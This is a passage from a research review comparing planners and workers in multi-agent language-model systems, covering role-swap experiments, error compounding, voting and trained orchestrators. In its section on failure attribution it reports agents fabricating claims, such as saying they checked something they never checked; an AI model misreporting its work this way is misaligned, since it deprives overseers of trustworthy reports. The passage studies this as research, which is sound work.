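Turning on the orchestrator's thinking gained between 10 and 15 points, far more than any increase in worker size did. With it on, workers nearly nineteen times as large answered only one more question. The researchers infer that good planning can make up for weak workers, so money is better spent on the orchestrator's reasoning than on larger workers.

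A larger orchestrator didn't reliably help either. The researchers describe its gains as moderate, but with thinking on for every component and 8-billion-parameter workers, the 32-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 21.2%, lower than the 24.8% scored by the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger orchestrator scored 22.4% with 1.7-billion-parameter workers and 23.6% with 32-billion-parameter workers. If neither role's size matters, something else may be limiting the system, such as the quality of the search tool or the difficulty of the remaining questions.

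Thinking made the difference, so it would be fairer to compare the roles by turning it on for one at a time. The researchers did this on several benchmarks, using the same 8-billion-parameter model in every role. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, AIME of competition mathematics, and MuSiQue of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

| Benchmark | No thinking | Workers only | Orchestrator only | Both | Orchestrator effect | Worker effect |
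|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 12.7 | 15.8 | 23.0 | 24.8 | +9.7 | +2.5 |
| GPQA | 42.4 | 41.9 | 58.6 | 58.6 | +16.5 | −0.3 |
| AIME | 20.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | +32.5 | +2.5 |
| MuSiQue | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The largest effect was on AIME, where the orchestrator, once it could think, stopped calling tools and solved the problems itself. On GPQA, tool calls fell from 72 to 5 across 198 questions. Since the workers contributed little or nothing, these scores measure how well the orchestrator solves problems when it has time to reason, not how well it directs workers.

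The orchestrator's thinking accounts for only part of the team's AIME score. The same model working alone, with thinking but without tools, scored 36.7%. The team's higher score depended on a structured memory, a running record of the analysis and earlier steps. When the researchers removed the memory, the team's score fell to the same 36.7%.

GAIA offers better evidence about planning. On one question that refers to a video, the orchestrator without thinking kept calling a video tool that didn't exist until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it detected the problem and worked around it with a single call. So some of the gain came from better decisions about what to delegate. But thinking also cut the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1 per question, and each worker gets only one turn per call. The workers had so little to do that their size could hardly have mattered much.

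The system did need its workers' tools, even though a small model could apparently operate the search tool about as well as a large one. Removing the web searcher lowered the GAIA score from 23.0% to 13.3%.

The advantage of thinking in the orchestrator disappeared on MuSiQue, where the system made roughly 260 to 330 tool calls over 200 questions in every configuration. The effects are small enough that chance could easily hide a real difference. Still, this is what one would expect if the orchestrator's large advantage elsewhere came partly from doing work the workers would otherwise have done.

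It is thus reasonable to call this system planner-limited on GAIA, if planning includes the model's reasoning about the answer. The GAIA result is weaker evidence that a model that only splits tasks would hold back strong workers.

### Remembering and replanning

A planner that works in rounds also has to keep track of what has happened. The memory test by Dong and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how much this matters. It allowed more rounds than the main test, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the grid.

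Giving memory to the planner alone raised the score by 11 to 34 percentage points in all nine pairs of models tested. The score rose from 69.5% to 86.6% with GPT-5 directing GPT-5-mini, and from 28.0% to 62.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. Without memory, a planner may repeat a failed step or assume that a step succeeded.

Dong and colleagues found that giving the executor memory as well made little difference overall. This held for seven pairs, but in the two with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner, systems with separate memories for both roles scored about 10 points higher than those with memory for the planner alone. The researchers didn't test a system in which only the executor had memory, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the planner's memory from that of the executor's.

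Memory of earlier rounds added 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gain from a better planner in the main grid was about the same, at 35 points, when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash in directing Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer can give a weak planner memory without otherwise making it more capable, and people can read the record. This might recover some of the loss from a weak planner, although Dong and colleagues didn't test memory with the two weakest planners, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

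### When the score grades the plan

Another large experiment seems to support the planner decisively. In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) built a system for managing energy use in buildings. An orchestrator directs 11 specialist workers, which together have 72 tools for jobs such as changing a heating system's settings or running a simulation. The researchers wrote 53 test requests and ran each with 25 pairings of orchestrator and worker models in each of three modes, 3,975 runs in total. The models ranged from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-4o-mini.

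One study concludes that performance depends mainly on the orchestrator. With GPT-4o-mini as the orchestrator, scores remained high even with the smallest workers, and reached over 90% even in the worst of the three modes. Improving the workers under a weak orchestrator raised scores only slightly.

But the score doesn't measure whether the final answer was right. For each request, the researchers specified which workers the system should use, which tools they should call, in what order and with what inputs. The score combines four quantities:

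- the share of the expected workers that took part
- the share of the expected tools that the system called
- the share of the expected steps that it carried out in order, with the right worker and tools
- the share of the expected inputs that it supplied correctly.

In two of the modes, which the researchers call centralised, the orchestrator decides all of these in its plan, and the workers can follow its choices or depart from them. A good orchestrator therefore earns nearly the whole score before any worker acts, and the score doesn't rise if a worker interprets a simulation's output better. The score also gives little credit to a different plan that would work equally well.

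The third mode, decentralised, is a fairer test because the workers choose their own tools and inputs. But the orchestrator still chooses the workers and the order of the steps, and the score used to compare pairings combines these decisions with the workers' own. A comparison based on correct final answers would be more convincing.

The three modes also show how much a planner's performance can depend on its prompt. In one centralised mode, the orchestrator read full descriptions of every tool before writing its plan, and the system chose 22% of the expected tools on average. In the other centralised mode, the orchestrator first picked the tools it would probably need from a list of names, then read only their descriptions. This raised the share to 69% with the same model, which suggests that a planner may appear weak because it has too much to read.

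Multi-tool requests were harder than requests that involved several workers. The difficult part was turning an ordinary sentence into a call to the right function with the right inputs. The centralised modes assign this job to the orchestrator, though many people would call it execution. If the developers had given it to the workers instead, the workers could have looked more important, even with the same models.

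### A larger model can be worse at a role

Size is a poor guide to strength for executors as well as for planners. In Dong and colleagues' memory test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the plans, but Gemini 2.5 Flash executed them better than Pro did under all four memory settings. When the planner and executor shared a memory, Pro scored 49.0% as executor and Flash scored 79.6%. Similarly, in the main grid, GPT-5-nano's plans succeeded more often when GPT-5-nano carried them out than when GPT-5-mini did, and Claude Sonnet 4 did better with its own plans than with those of the larger Opus 4.1.

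The negative worker effect for the GPT pair may therefore mean that GPT-5-mini isn't a better executor than GPT-5-nano. It doesn't show that executor quality makes no difference. To test whether it does, an experimenter could first test the models on single steps with correct instructions, then use the results to choose a weak and a strong worker.

Stronger workers may do worse because they are more likely to change the plan. In the centralised modes of OptAgent, workers followed the plan in 87% of runs when they were smaller than the orchestrator, and about 8 percentage points less often when they were larger. Runs scored 26 points lower on average when workers departed from the plan. Leaving out tools lowered the score most, while changing the tools' inputs slightly improved it.

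Some of this penalty comes from the scoring rule, which deducts points when a worker leaves out an expected tool, even if the tool was unnecessary. Workers may also change bad plans more often, in which case the low score isn't their fault. Even so, Jiang and colleagues give a plausible account of how a capable worker could fail, by reconsidering a correct plan and breaking a later step that depended on it.

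They also found that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters failed completely in 49% of runs, compared with 45% for the one with 1.7 billion. They suggest that the smaller model just follows instructions, while the 4-billion-parameter one tries to plan but isn't good enough at it. The 30-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse than one with 9 billion, but they note that the larger model was more likely to time out on their computers and that the two came from different developers.

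### Which tasks favour which role?

A strong planner seems to matter most when a few early decisions determine everything that follows and the remaining steps are simple. For example, when a system pays a bill or changes a building's settings, one wrong input ruins the result, and the worker has neither the information nor the permission to correct it. The planner also matters more if it has to detect failures and try again, or if it does much of the reasoning itself.

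Strong workers seem to matter most in tasks that require extensive reading or searching. The planner may easily specify what to look for, but the worker has to recognise it among hundreds of irrelevant passages. Wu and colleagues' results on school mathematics, where the solver was the bottleneck, suggest the same is true of tasks that need careful calculation.

On some tasks, it is best not to split the work. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same computing budget. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 57% and a team with an orchestrator scored 28%. But on financial analysis, where the workers could look into regulatory news, company filings and business operations at the same time, the team scored 63% and the single agent scored 35%.

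For instance, a single agent crafted a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and moving the diorite to the crafting grid. A team assigned one worker to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every worker could already see the inventory and look up the recipe immediately. Only the third worker did anything useful. A role-swap experiment that requires the orchestrator to delegate can't credit it for choosing to have one worker do the whole job.

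A strong planner is more valuable when workers have narrow jobs and limited context, as they do in the safety proposals. Dong and colleagues' executors worked under similar restrictions, and a weak enough planner lowered performance by 11 to 31 points. A developer could make the system depend less on the planner by giving workers broader jobs, as in Kim and colleagues' web research, but the workers would then make more decisions that nobody had checked in advance.

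## Do workers still fail when the plan is right?

Role-swap experiments measure how much each role adds to a system's success, but they don't show why a particular run failed. An experimenter can separate planning errors from execution errors by supplying a correct plan and seeing what still goes wrong.

Suppose a system completes 36% of its tasks when it writes its own plans and 60% when it receives correct ones. With the same workers, better plans could raise the completion rate by at most 24 percentage points. The other 40% of tasks are failures of execution, because the workers failed them even with correct plans.

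### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan is a sequence of these words, which the model receives one per turn. Each turn, the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "drive" is worth 12 and "alone" is worth −40, the right answers after those two words are 12 and −28.

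The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

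The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and much worse when they also had to look up each number.

Larger models lasted many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off, although no model family had more than four sizes to compare. The task needs no extra knowledge or cleverer plan, so this is good evidence that stronger workers are worth having even when every step is trivial. Small gains per step matter because errors compound. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time from about 69 to about 690.

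Written reasoning helped even more. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large open models, couldn't handle more than six words at once in tests by Sinha and colleagues. With it, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 values in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and newer ones can presumably go further.

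A planner can't make execution reliable just by cutting the work into the smallest possible pieces. With the total number of additions fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse when it received them over many tiny turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very small or very large batches and badly with medium ones. The best subtask size may therefore depend on the worker.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. One possible reason is that long inputs are harder to handle. Another is that a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

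To separate the two, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its last reported total, even if that total was wrong. A model could therefore score 100% with a history full of errors. But accuracy on the hundredth turn fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

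When the history contained no errors, models of over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect on the hundredth turn, so increasing model size largely solved the problem of length. It didn't solve self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a series of mistakes with another. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

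Asking the Gemma models to check their previous totals helped at first, but the checks filled their context sooner. The same instruction did almost nothing for Qwen3 models that already had thinking turned on. Removing all but the most recent turns worked better. That is possible in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

Giving each subtask to a fresh worker provides some of the same protection, since the worker doesn't receive a long record of mistakes. But the decomposer then has to choose what information to pass on. If it includes a wrong intermediate result, the worker will build on it.

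Self-conditioning may be common outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, the question-answering benchmark, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that whether a step in these runs was correct is often a matter of judgement. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it lacks an alternative, rather than because of self-conditioning.

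### The Tower of Hanoi

A more famous test of supplied plans uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A simple recursion solves the puzzle by moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest disk to the target peg, then moving the others on top of it. With n disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

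Shojaee and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models that write out their reasoning solve small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but fail completely once the puzzles grow large enough. Putting the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt reportedly didn't help. The researchers interpreted the results as evidence of a limit on the models' ability to reason.

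Sinha and colleagues object that the models already knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves before they went wrong. If so, supplying the algorithm gave them nothing new. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete a ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time, and at 99% it would almost never succeed. The models would then have failed at execution, and the fact that supplying the algorithm didn't help would support that reading.

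Another objection, from Lawsen's reply *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), is that the largest puzzles have solutions too long for the models' output limits. Lawsen also argues that models can write a short program that generates the moves. At ten tokens per move, a fifteen-disk puzzle would need over 300,000 tokens. A ten-disk puzzle would need only about 10,000, so the output limit is a much weaker explanation for failures at that size.

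These objections explain why a model might fail even when it has the right method. The failure still matters, because having the method doesn't make a worker more useful to the system if it can't finish the job.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how much the setup around the workers can matter. It reportedly used small models to solve the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake. The decomposition was fixed in advance. Each model call chose only the next move, and several calls voted on every move.

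Voting can make an unreliable worker extremely reliable. Suppose each call is right with probability p, every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, and the system accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead. If the calls fail independently, then

chance of accepting the wrong answer = 1 / [1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ]

With p = 0.999 and one call per move, the system would make about 1,000 mistakes on average in the twenty-disk puzzle. If it waits for a lead of three votes, the chance of a mistake on each move falls to about one in a billion, and it would solve the puzzle 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.9, it would need a lead of nine votes to succeed more than 99% of the time.

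But Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting improved their running totals only slightly. One likely reason is that all the votes came from the same model reading the same history, including the same earlier mistakes. Voting removes random errors but not errors that the voters share. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, a worker needs only the rule, the current position of the disks and perhaps the last move, so it doesn't need to see how the earlier moves were made.

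As with the quantified Boolean formulas, the decomposer needed only one rule, which people knew before the system started. The puzzle also suits voting unusually well because every move has one right answer. Votes are harder to compare when the subtask is to write a paragraph or judge whether a source is reliable.

### Where errors start when agents plan for themselves

Most agents write their own plans, so researchers usually look for the causes of failure in records of what the agents did. Their findings depend heavily on what they count as planning.

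Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of which were answering questions. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, read each record in full and mark the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. They then classified the errors by what the system was doing at the time:

| Stage at which the error arose | Failed runs |
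|---|---|
| Receiving the task and setting its limits | 13 |
| Choosing a plan, an action or a delegation | 24 |
| Carrying out an operation | 34 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Checking a result | 9 |
| Recovering from an error or delivering the answer | 5 |

On this count, planning accounts for 25% of the failures and execution for 36%. But in ten of the errors made on receiving the task, a manager agent garbled the question or replaced it with a different one before passing it to its team. These are also orchestrator mistakes, and adding them to the 24 planning errors gives 34, the same as the number of execution errors.

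Classifying the same 95 runs differently gives other figures. The researchers describe 42% of the errors as wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% as fabrications, such as claiming to have checked something the agent never checked. In 56 runs (59%), the problem lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so returning to an earlier state and continuing would have repeated the fault. Planning's share could be from a quarter to more than half, depending on the definition.

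No human checked these labels directly, but people had previously marked the decisive step in 88 of the runs, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of these runs, but in only 45% of the longer runs by Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and specialised workers. Some disagreement is natural because Claude was looking for the earliest error, which can differ from the decisive one. In 37 runs Claude chose an earlier step than the human labellers, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Looking for the earliest error therefore tends to increase the share of failures attributed to planning.

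In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full collection, a content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of these 25 runs. A developer who relied on their labels might spend time improving a web-searching worker when the surrounding program had failed.

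A much larger study is less precise about planning. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks. They made the tasks longer in a controlled way and used a language model to label the failures. They attribute 72.5% of failures to risks that arise while the agent is working and 27.5% to limitations in its design, such as poor memory. Planning errors are only part of the 72.5%, which also includes misunderstood instructions, unexpected changes in the environment and the accumulation of earlier mistakes.

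The boundaries between their categories are also debatable. In one of their examples, an agent has to find the answer with the most upvotes, but it forgets to change the sorting from "New" to "Top" and cites a comment with few votes. They call this a planning error, but many people would say the agent had the right plan and carried it out badly.

The labels are fairly consistent. On 40 failed runs, two experts' labels had a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The language model and one expert reached 0.84, also on 40 runs. But 40 runs is a small sample for seven categories, and agreement on a label doesn't show that fixing that error would have saved the run.

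The robot tasks in this study are nearly the opposite of a supplied-plan experiment. The model writes a complete sequence of movements and grasps, and a simulator carries it out, so no worker model can misread the plan. As the tasks became longer, the success rate fell from 93% to 7% for the GPT-5 model and from 96% to 4% for the Claude model. Some failures may still be execution errors, because the plan has to include exact gripper positions and a simulated grasp can slip. Still, the result suggests that a planner can fail on long tasks even when execution is mostly mechanical.

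*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead graded the plans themselves. When 12 models had to write a complete plan in advance, GPT-5 got 74.5% right and GPT-4o, an older model, got 19.5%. About 44% of GPT-4o's plans violated a constraint, 36% contained a logical error and 34% left out part of the task (a plan could have several faults). Violated constraints were also GPT-5's most common fault, at 16%. A language model made these judgements. The figures show which mistakes planners make, but not what share of failed runs is due to planning, because nobody executed the plans in this part of the study.

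### When agents don't follow their own plans

It is also hard to judge a plan from a run if the agent didn't follow it. Oota and colleagues had each model write a plan, then gave the plan to a general-purpose agent that ran on the same model and chose its next action after each observation. They tested three models on simulated household tasks, software repairs and two sets of web tasks.

They report that the agents kept to the structure of the declared plan in only 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, though their detailed results include one lower figure, 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, the figures range from 42% to 68%. Longer plans were much harder to keep to. On the household tasks, agents kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

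The test was strict: an agent could take extra actions, but it had to complete every checkable step in the declared order. Missing one step meant failure, and an agent is more likely to miss one in a longer plan. The measure is also noisy. The program that checked the runs had kappas of only 0.31 and 0.34 with two human annotators, and the annotators had a kappa of only 0.35 with each other, so people apparently also find it hard to agree on whether an agent has followed a plan.

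If the agent carries out only half of a good plan, the final score can make the plan look bad. On the household tasks, a language model gave DeepSeek-V4's plans an average of 2.84 out of 3, yet the general-purpose agent completed only 48% of the tasks. With a system that split the task into subgoals and sent each one to a worker in the planned order, DeepSeek-V4 completed 84%, although its plans were rated slightly lower, at 2.72.

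Part of that gain came from the different kind of plan and the different division of work. A simpler comparison is between the general-purpose agent and one that has to follow a fixed plan from beginning to end. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Model | Household tasks, general agent | Household tasks, fixed plan | WebArena, general agent | WebArena, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
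| DeepSeek-V4 | 48 | 56 | 47 | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 54 | 55 | 34 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 15 | 52 | 30 | 29 |

Holding the agent to its plan greatly improved Gemma's results on the household tasks but worsened DeepSeek's on WebArena. Websites often differ from what the planner expected, so being free to depart from the plan may be more valuable there. The share of plans that agents followed therefore doesn't measure how much harm the departures did.

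Plan ratings predicted success poorly. On the household tasks, the correlation between a plan's rating and whether the task succeeded never exceeded 0.18. Either the plans differed too little in quality to affect the outcome, or the rater couldn't detect the differences that mattered.

This also affects role-swap experiments. If workers ignore much of the plan, replacing a weak planner with a strong one will change little, and planning will seem unimportant, even though it might matter a great deal with workers that follow the plan.

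### Counting errors and fixing them

Even with perfect failure labels, a developer wouldn't know which component to improve. If 40 of 100 tasks have unsound plans, and the workers fail on 24 of the 60 with sound plans, 36 tasks succeed. Someone who attributes each failure to its earliest error will count 40 planning failures and 24 execution failures, and will probably recommend a better planner.

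But if the workers would fail on 40% of tasks whichever plan they received, perfect plans alone or perfect workers alone would raise the number of successes to 60. Planning has the higher failure count only because it comes first, so the 16 runs that would have failed at both stages are counted as planning failures.

Real failures can also have more than one cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 34 of their 95 runs, another error, unrelated to the earliest one, contributed to the failure. In those runs, fixing only the earliest error might not have prevented the failure. The researchers also listed which safeguards could have caught each error, but they say that this is a judgement based on the records and that they didn't rerun the agents with the safeguards.

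Measuring how much a repair helps requires making it and running the system again, which *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did for a single decision. Its agent, which used the small model Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions by following links between facts in a network that was guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. The paper compared three ways of choosing links: taking the one that looked best at each step, keeping several promising paths at once (beam search), and simulating what would follow from each choice (lookahead).

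Lookahead did better, especially on questions that needed many steps. The three methods performed equally well when the researchers forced the agent to start with a correct link, and all three failed when the forced first link was a trap, which looks good but leads to a bad part of the network. So on these questions, most of the difference between the methods came from the first decision.

Suppose one link scores 0.8 and leads to a dead end, while another scores 0.6 and leads to the answer. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring link will fail, however carefully it considers each later step. An agent that simulates one more step before choosing will see the dead end. Keeping several paths helps only if the better one is among those kept at the first step, and Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of paths there are networks in which it isn't. Their proof covers the worst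 case and doesn't show how often this happens.

With the full lookahead method, Llama 3.1 8B often did better than GPT-4o did with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A better planning procedure may therefore make up for a weaker planner model. But the method requires knowing what each action will lead to and how good the result is, which is much easier to work out in a network of facts than on a live website.

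Differences between the tasks explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Sinha and colleagues, who attribute failures on long tasks to execution. Following a link in the network always works, so a wrong choice is almost the only way to fail. In the running-total task, all the choices have already been made, so failures come from execution.

Fixing plans brought much smaller gains in an experiment on more ordinary tasks. Sun and colleagues had three models write plans for 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, criticised each plan without giving away the answer, and the original model revised it. The same executor then ran both versions of each plan. ToolSandbox measures how closely a run matches the expected one. τ²-bench gives a reward for completing the task, shown here out of 100.

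| Benchmark and model | Plans judged correct, before → after (%) | Execution score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5 → 84.5 | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5 → 88.0 | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5 → 92.0 | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0 → 65.5 | 56 → 63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5 → 62.5 | 58 → 61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0 → 83.5 | 62 → 69 |

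On τ²-bench, the share of correct plans rose by 30 to 40 points, but the execution score rose by only 3 to 7. Counting faulty plans would have greatly overestimated the gain from correcting them.

One reason is that the executors often succeeded without a correct plan. GPT-4o scored 56 on τ²-bench when only 35% of its plans were correct. If the reward is roughly the share of tasks completed, it must have completed at least 21% of all tasks using plans the judge had rejected. It also scored 54 with no plan. Some of the rejected plans may have been good enough, and in other cases the executor probably worked out what to do as it went.

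## Can a small trained orchestrator get the most from stronger models?

Capable workers can often succeed with a faulty plan, so a small orchestrator may only need to give them roughly the right work. In 2025 several groups used reinforcement learning to train small models for this job, rewarding them based on whether the whole system succeeded. In the developers' own tests, the resulting systems scored higher than the large models did alone. This is the strongest evidence that a small model need not limit larger ones. It is less clear whether these systems succeed because the small models split tasks well.

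### Training an 8B orchestrator

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B as an orchestrator. On each of up to 50 turns, it reasons about the task, calls a tool and reads the result. Its tools include web search, a code interpreter and other language models, among them GPT-5. It chooses between the models using short descriptions that another model wrote after seeing how each one did on ten training tasks. According to its description, for example, Qwen3-32B is strong at mathematics and biology but makes mistakes with exact chemical names.

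During training, the orchestrator makes several attempts at each task. A failed attempt earns nothing. A successful one earns

reward = a × correctness + b × cheapness + c × speed + a term for each tool the user wants it to use

where each quantity runs from 0 for the lowest value in the batch of attempts to 1 for the highest, and the weights express what the user cares about. Suppose a user gives correctness and cheapness a weight of 1 each and ignores the rest, and the attempts cost between 5 and 25 cents. A correct attempt earns 2 if it cost 5 cents, 1.75 if it cost 10 cents and 1 if it cost 25 cents. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. A user with confidential data could instead put weight on local search and on open models that run on the user's own server.

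Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so the orchestrator could not memorise which tool to call.

The reward does not measure whether the orchestrator divided the task. An orchestrator that sends the whole question to GPT-5 in a single call and gets the right answer earns the full reward for correctness and probably does well on cost too.

### An 8B model with GPT-5 at its disposal

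The table shows scores on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains very hard questions from many academic fields. Each FRAMES question requires facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and τ²-bench tests tool use in customer service conversations. The costs are averages for HLE and FRAMES.

| Model in charge | What it could call | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-bench | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
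| GPT-5 | Nothing | 23.4 | 66.3 | – | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | Basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | Basic tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic tools and models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |
| Trained orchestrator (8B) | Basic tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

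The trained orchestrator was only 2 to 3 points more accurate than GPT-5 with basic tools, but it cost less than a third as much. Su and colleagues give no margins of error. OpenAI had reported 84.2% for GPT-5 on τ²-bench, above the orchestrator's score, but Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result.

Most of the small model's improvement came from access to the larger models. On HLE, this access raised Qwen3-8B's score from 4.7% to 30.6% without any training, and training added another 6.5 points. The proportions are similar on the other two benchmarks. Training had a larger effect on cost, cutting it by two thirds.

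Training reduced the orchestrator's use of GPT-5, the expensive model. On average across the three benchmarks, the untrained orchestrator called GPT-5 six times per task, while the trained one called it 1.6 times. The trained one also made 1.7 calls per task to the cheaper GPT-5-mini and 1.3 to Qwen3-32B.

The orchestrator did more than forward questions. GPT-5 without tools scored 23.4% on HLE, so a model that only passed each question to GPT-5 should score about the same. The trained orchestrator scored nearly 14 points higher. But searching the web, running code, asking again and choosing between answers could all have contributed to this gain, and Su and colleagues ran no test that separates their effects from the effect of splitting the question.

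### Routing, asking again, choosing and splitting

An orchestrator can handle the earlier question, what share of company directors sit on two or more boards, in several ways. It can route the whole question to whichever model is likely to do best. It can also query repeatedly, by sending the question to several models or asking one to improve on another's attempt, and then select one of the replies. It decomposes the question only if it asks for something smaller, such as a list of one company's directors on a given date.

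An orchestrator can raise a system's score in any of these ways. A model that has learned which worker is best at programming may not have learned how to divide a programming problem. It would then be no use as the planner in a system where each worker receives only a small piece of the task.

The experiments in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) let us separate some of these effects. The orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter model developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI, writes the entire workflow before any worker starts. A workflow has up to five steps, each specifying an instruction, the worker that receives it, and whether that worker can read the results of earlier steps.

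The seven workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They were labelled only by number, so the Conductor had to learn their strengths by trial and error. It trained on 960 problems, with a reward of 0 for a workflow the software couldn't read, 0.5 for one it could read but that led to a wrong answer, and 1 for a correct final answer.

To measure the value of the written instructions, Nielsen and colleagues trained another version of the Conductor that chose only the workers and how their results were shared. Every worker received the same instruction, "Solve the user question". The table compares this version with the full Conductor and with the best individual worker on each benchmark. All workers had a limit of 4,096 tokens per call and used as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

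| System | MATH500 (mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) | RLPR (general reasoning) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 85.3 | 91.5 | 39.6 | 57.5 |
| Conductor without written subtasks | 88.5 | 92.8 | 42.0 | 58.6 |
| Full Conductor | 89.3 | 93.1 | 42.6 | 64.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, the Conductor kept more than three quarters of its gain over the best worker when it wrote no subtasks and only chose the workers and let them see one another's attempts. On LiveCodeBench, the written subtasks accounted for 5.7 of the 6.8 points gained, but the standard error on the Conductor's score was about 2 points, so the true figure could be considerably smaller.

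Nielsen and colleagues attribute the LiveCodeBench result to careful prompting, because programming problems have many constraints and formatting rules. So even this result may not be due to decomposition. A reminder to follow the required format can keep a correct program from failing the tests without dividing the problem.

In another test, GPT-5 carried out every step of the Conductor's workflows. Dividing the work this way raised the average score on three benchmarks absent from training only slightly, from 68.6% for GPT-5 alone to 69.8%. With the full pool of workers, the average reached 72.9%, so most of the benefit on these tasks came from having different models to choose from. However, the Conductor had learned to write workflows for a mixed team, and it might have divided the work better if it had trained with GPT-5 alone.

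### What the workflows look like

Some of the Conductor's published workflows do split the question. One problem asks how much more Pam pays for five $20 tickets at 30% off than Susan pays for four at 25% off. The Conductor asked one worker for Susan's total ($60), another for Pam's ($70) and a third for the difference. This is a proper decomposition, but any of the workers could surely have solved the whole problem.

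On harder problems, the steps are often so general that they would suit almost any task. One programming problem is to find the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, with costs that wrap around after a certain number. The Conductor used all five steps: understand the problem, analyse the network, develop a strategy, write the program and check it. The hard part is finding a strategy that works, and the Conductor gave all of that part to one worker.

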